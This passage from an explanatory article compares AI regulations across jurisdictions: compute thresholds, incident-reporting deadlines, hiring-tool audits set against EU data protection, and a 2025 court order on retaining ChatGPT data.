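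**Different national demands.** Most national differences work the same way. A model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations is presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but falls below the thresholds in California and South Korea. Its developer can obey all three laws by meeting the EU's duties. New York will require incident reports sooner than California normally does, so a developer can send both states their reports by New York's deadline, on the third day.

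Companies can reasonably reply that a report after three days will contain guesses, some of which may turn out to be misleading. But SB 53's exception for good-faith statements should protect a developer that labels its guesses as guesses. The remaining burden is cost, which matters most for companies with small legal teams.

New York City's audits of hiring tools compare applicants by race and sex, while EU data protection law forbids companies to process data on ethnic origin, with some exceptions. An employer that uses one tool in New York and Lyon can follow both rules by keeping separate records for each office. Even an applicant from Lyon for a job in New York needn't cause a conflict, because the city's rules let an audit report how many applicants had no recorded race or sex, though this makes the audit less informative.

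A US court order in May 2025 came much closer to creating a true conflict. In a copyright case, the court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, since they might be evidence. The order initially covered users in Europe, where data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased. That right has an exception for legal claims, so OpenAI could argue that keeping the data was lawful in Europe too, but European regulators didn't have to accept that an American lawsuit qualified. OpenAI objected to the order and lost at first, and its duty to keep new conversations ended that autumn.
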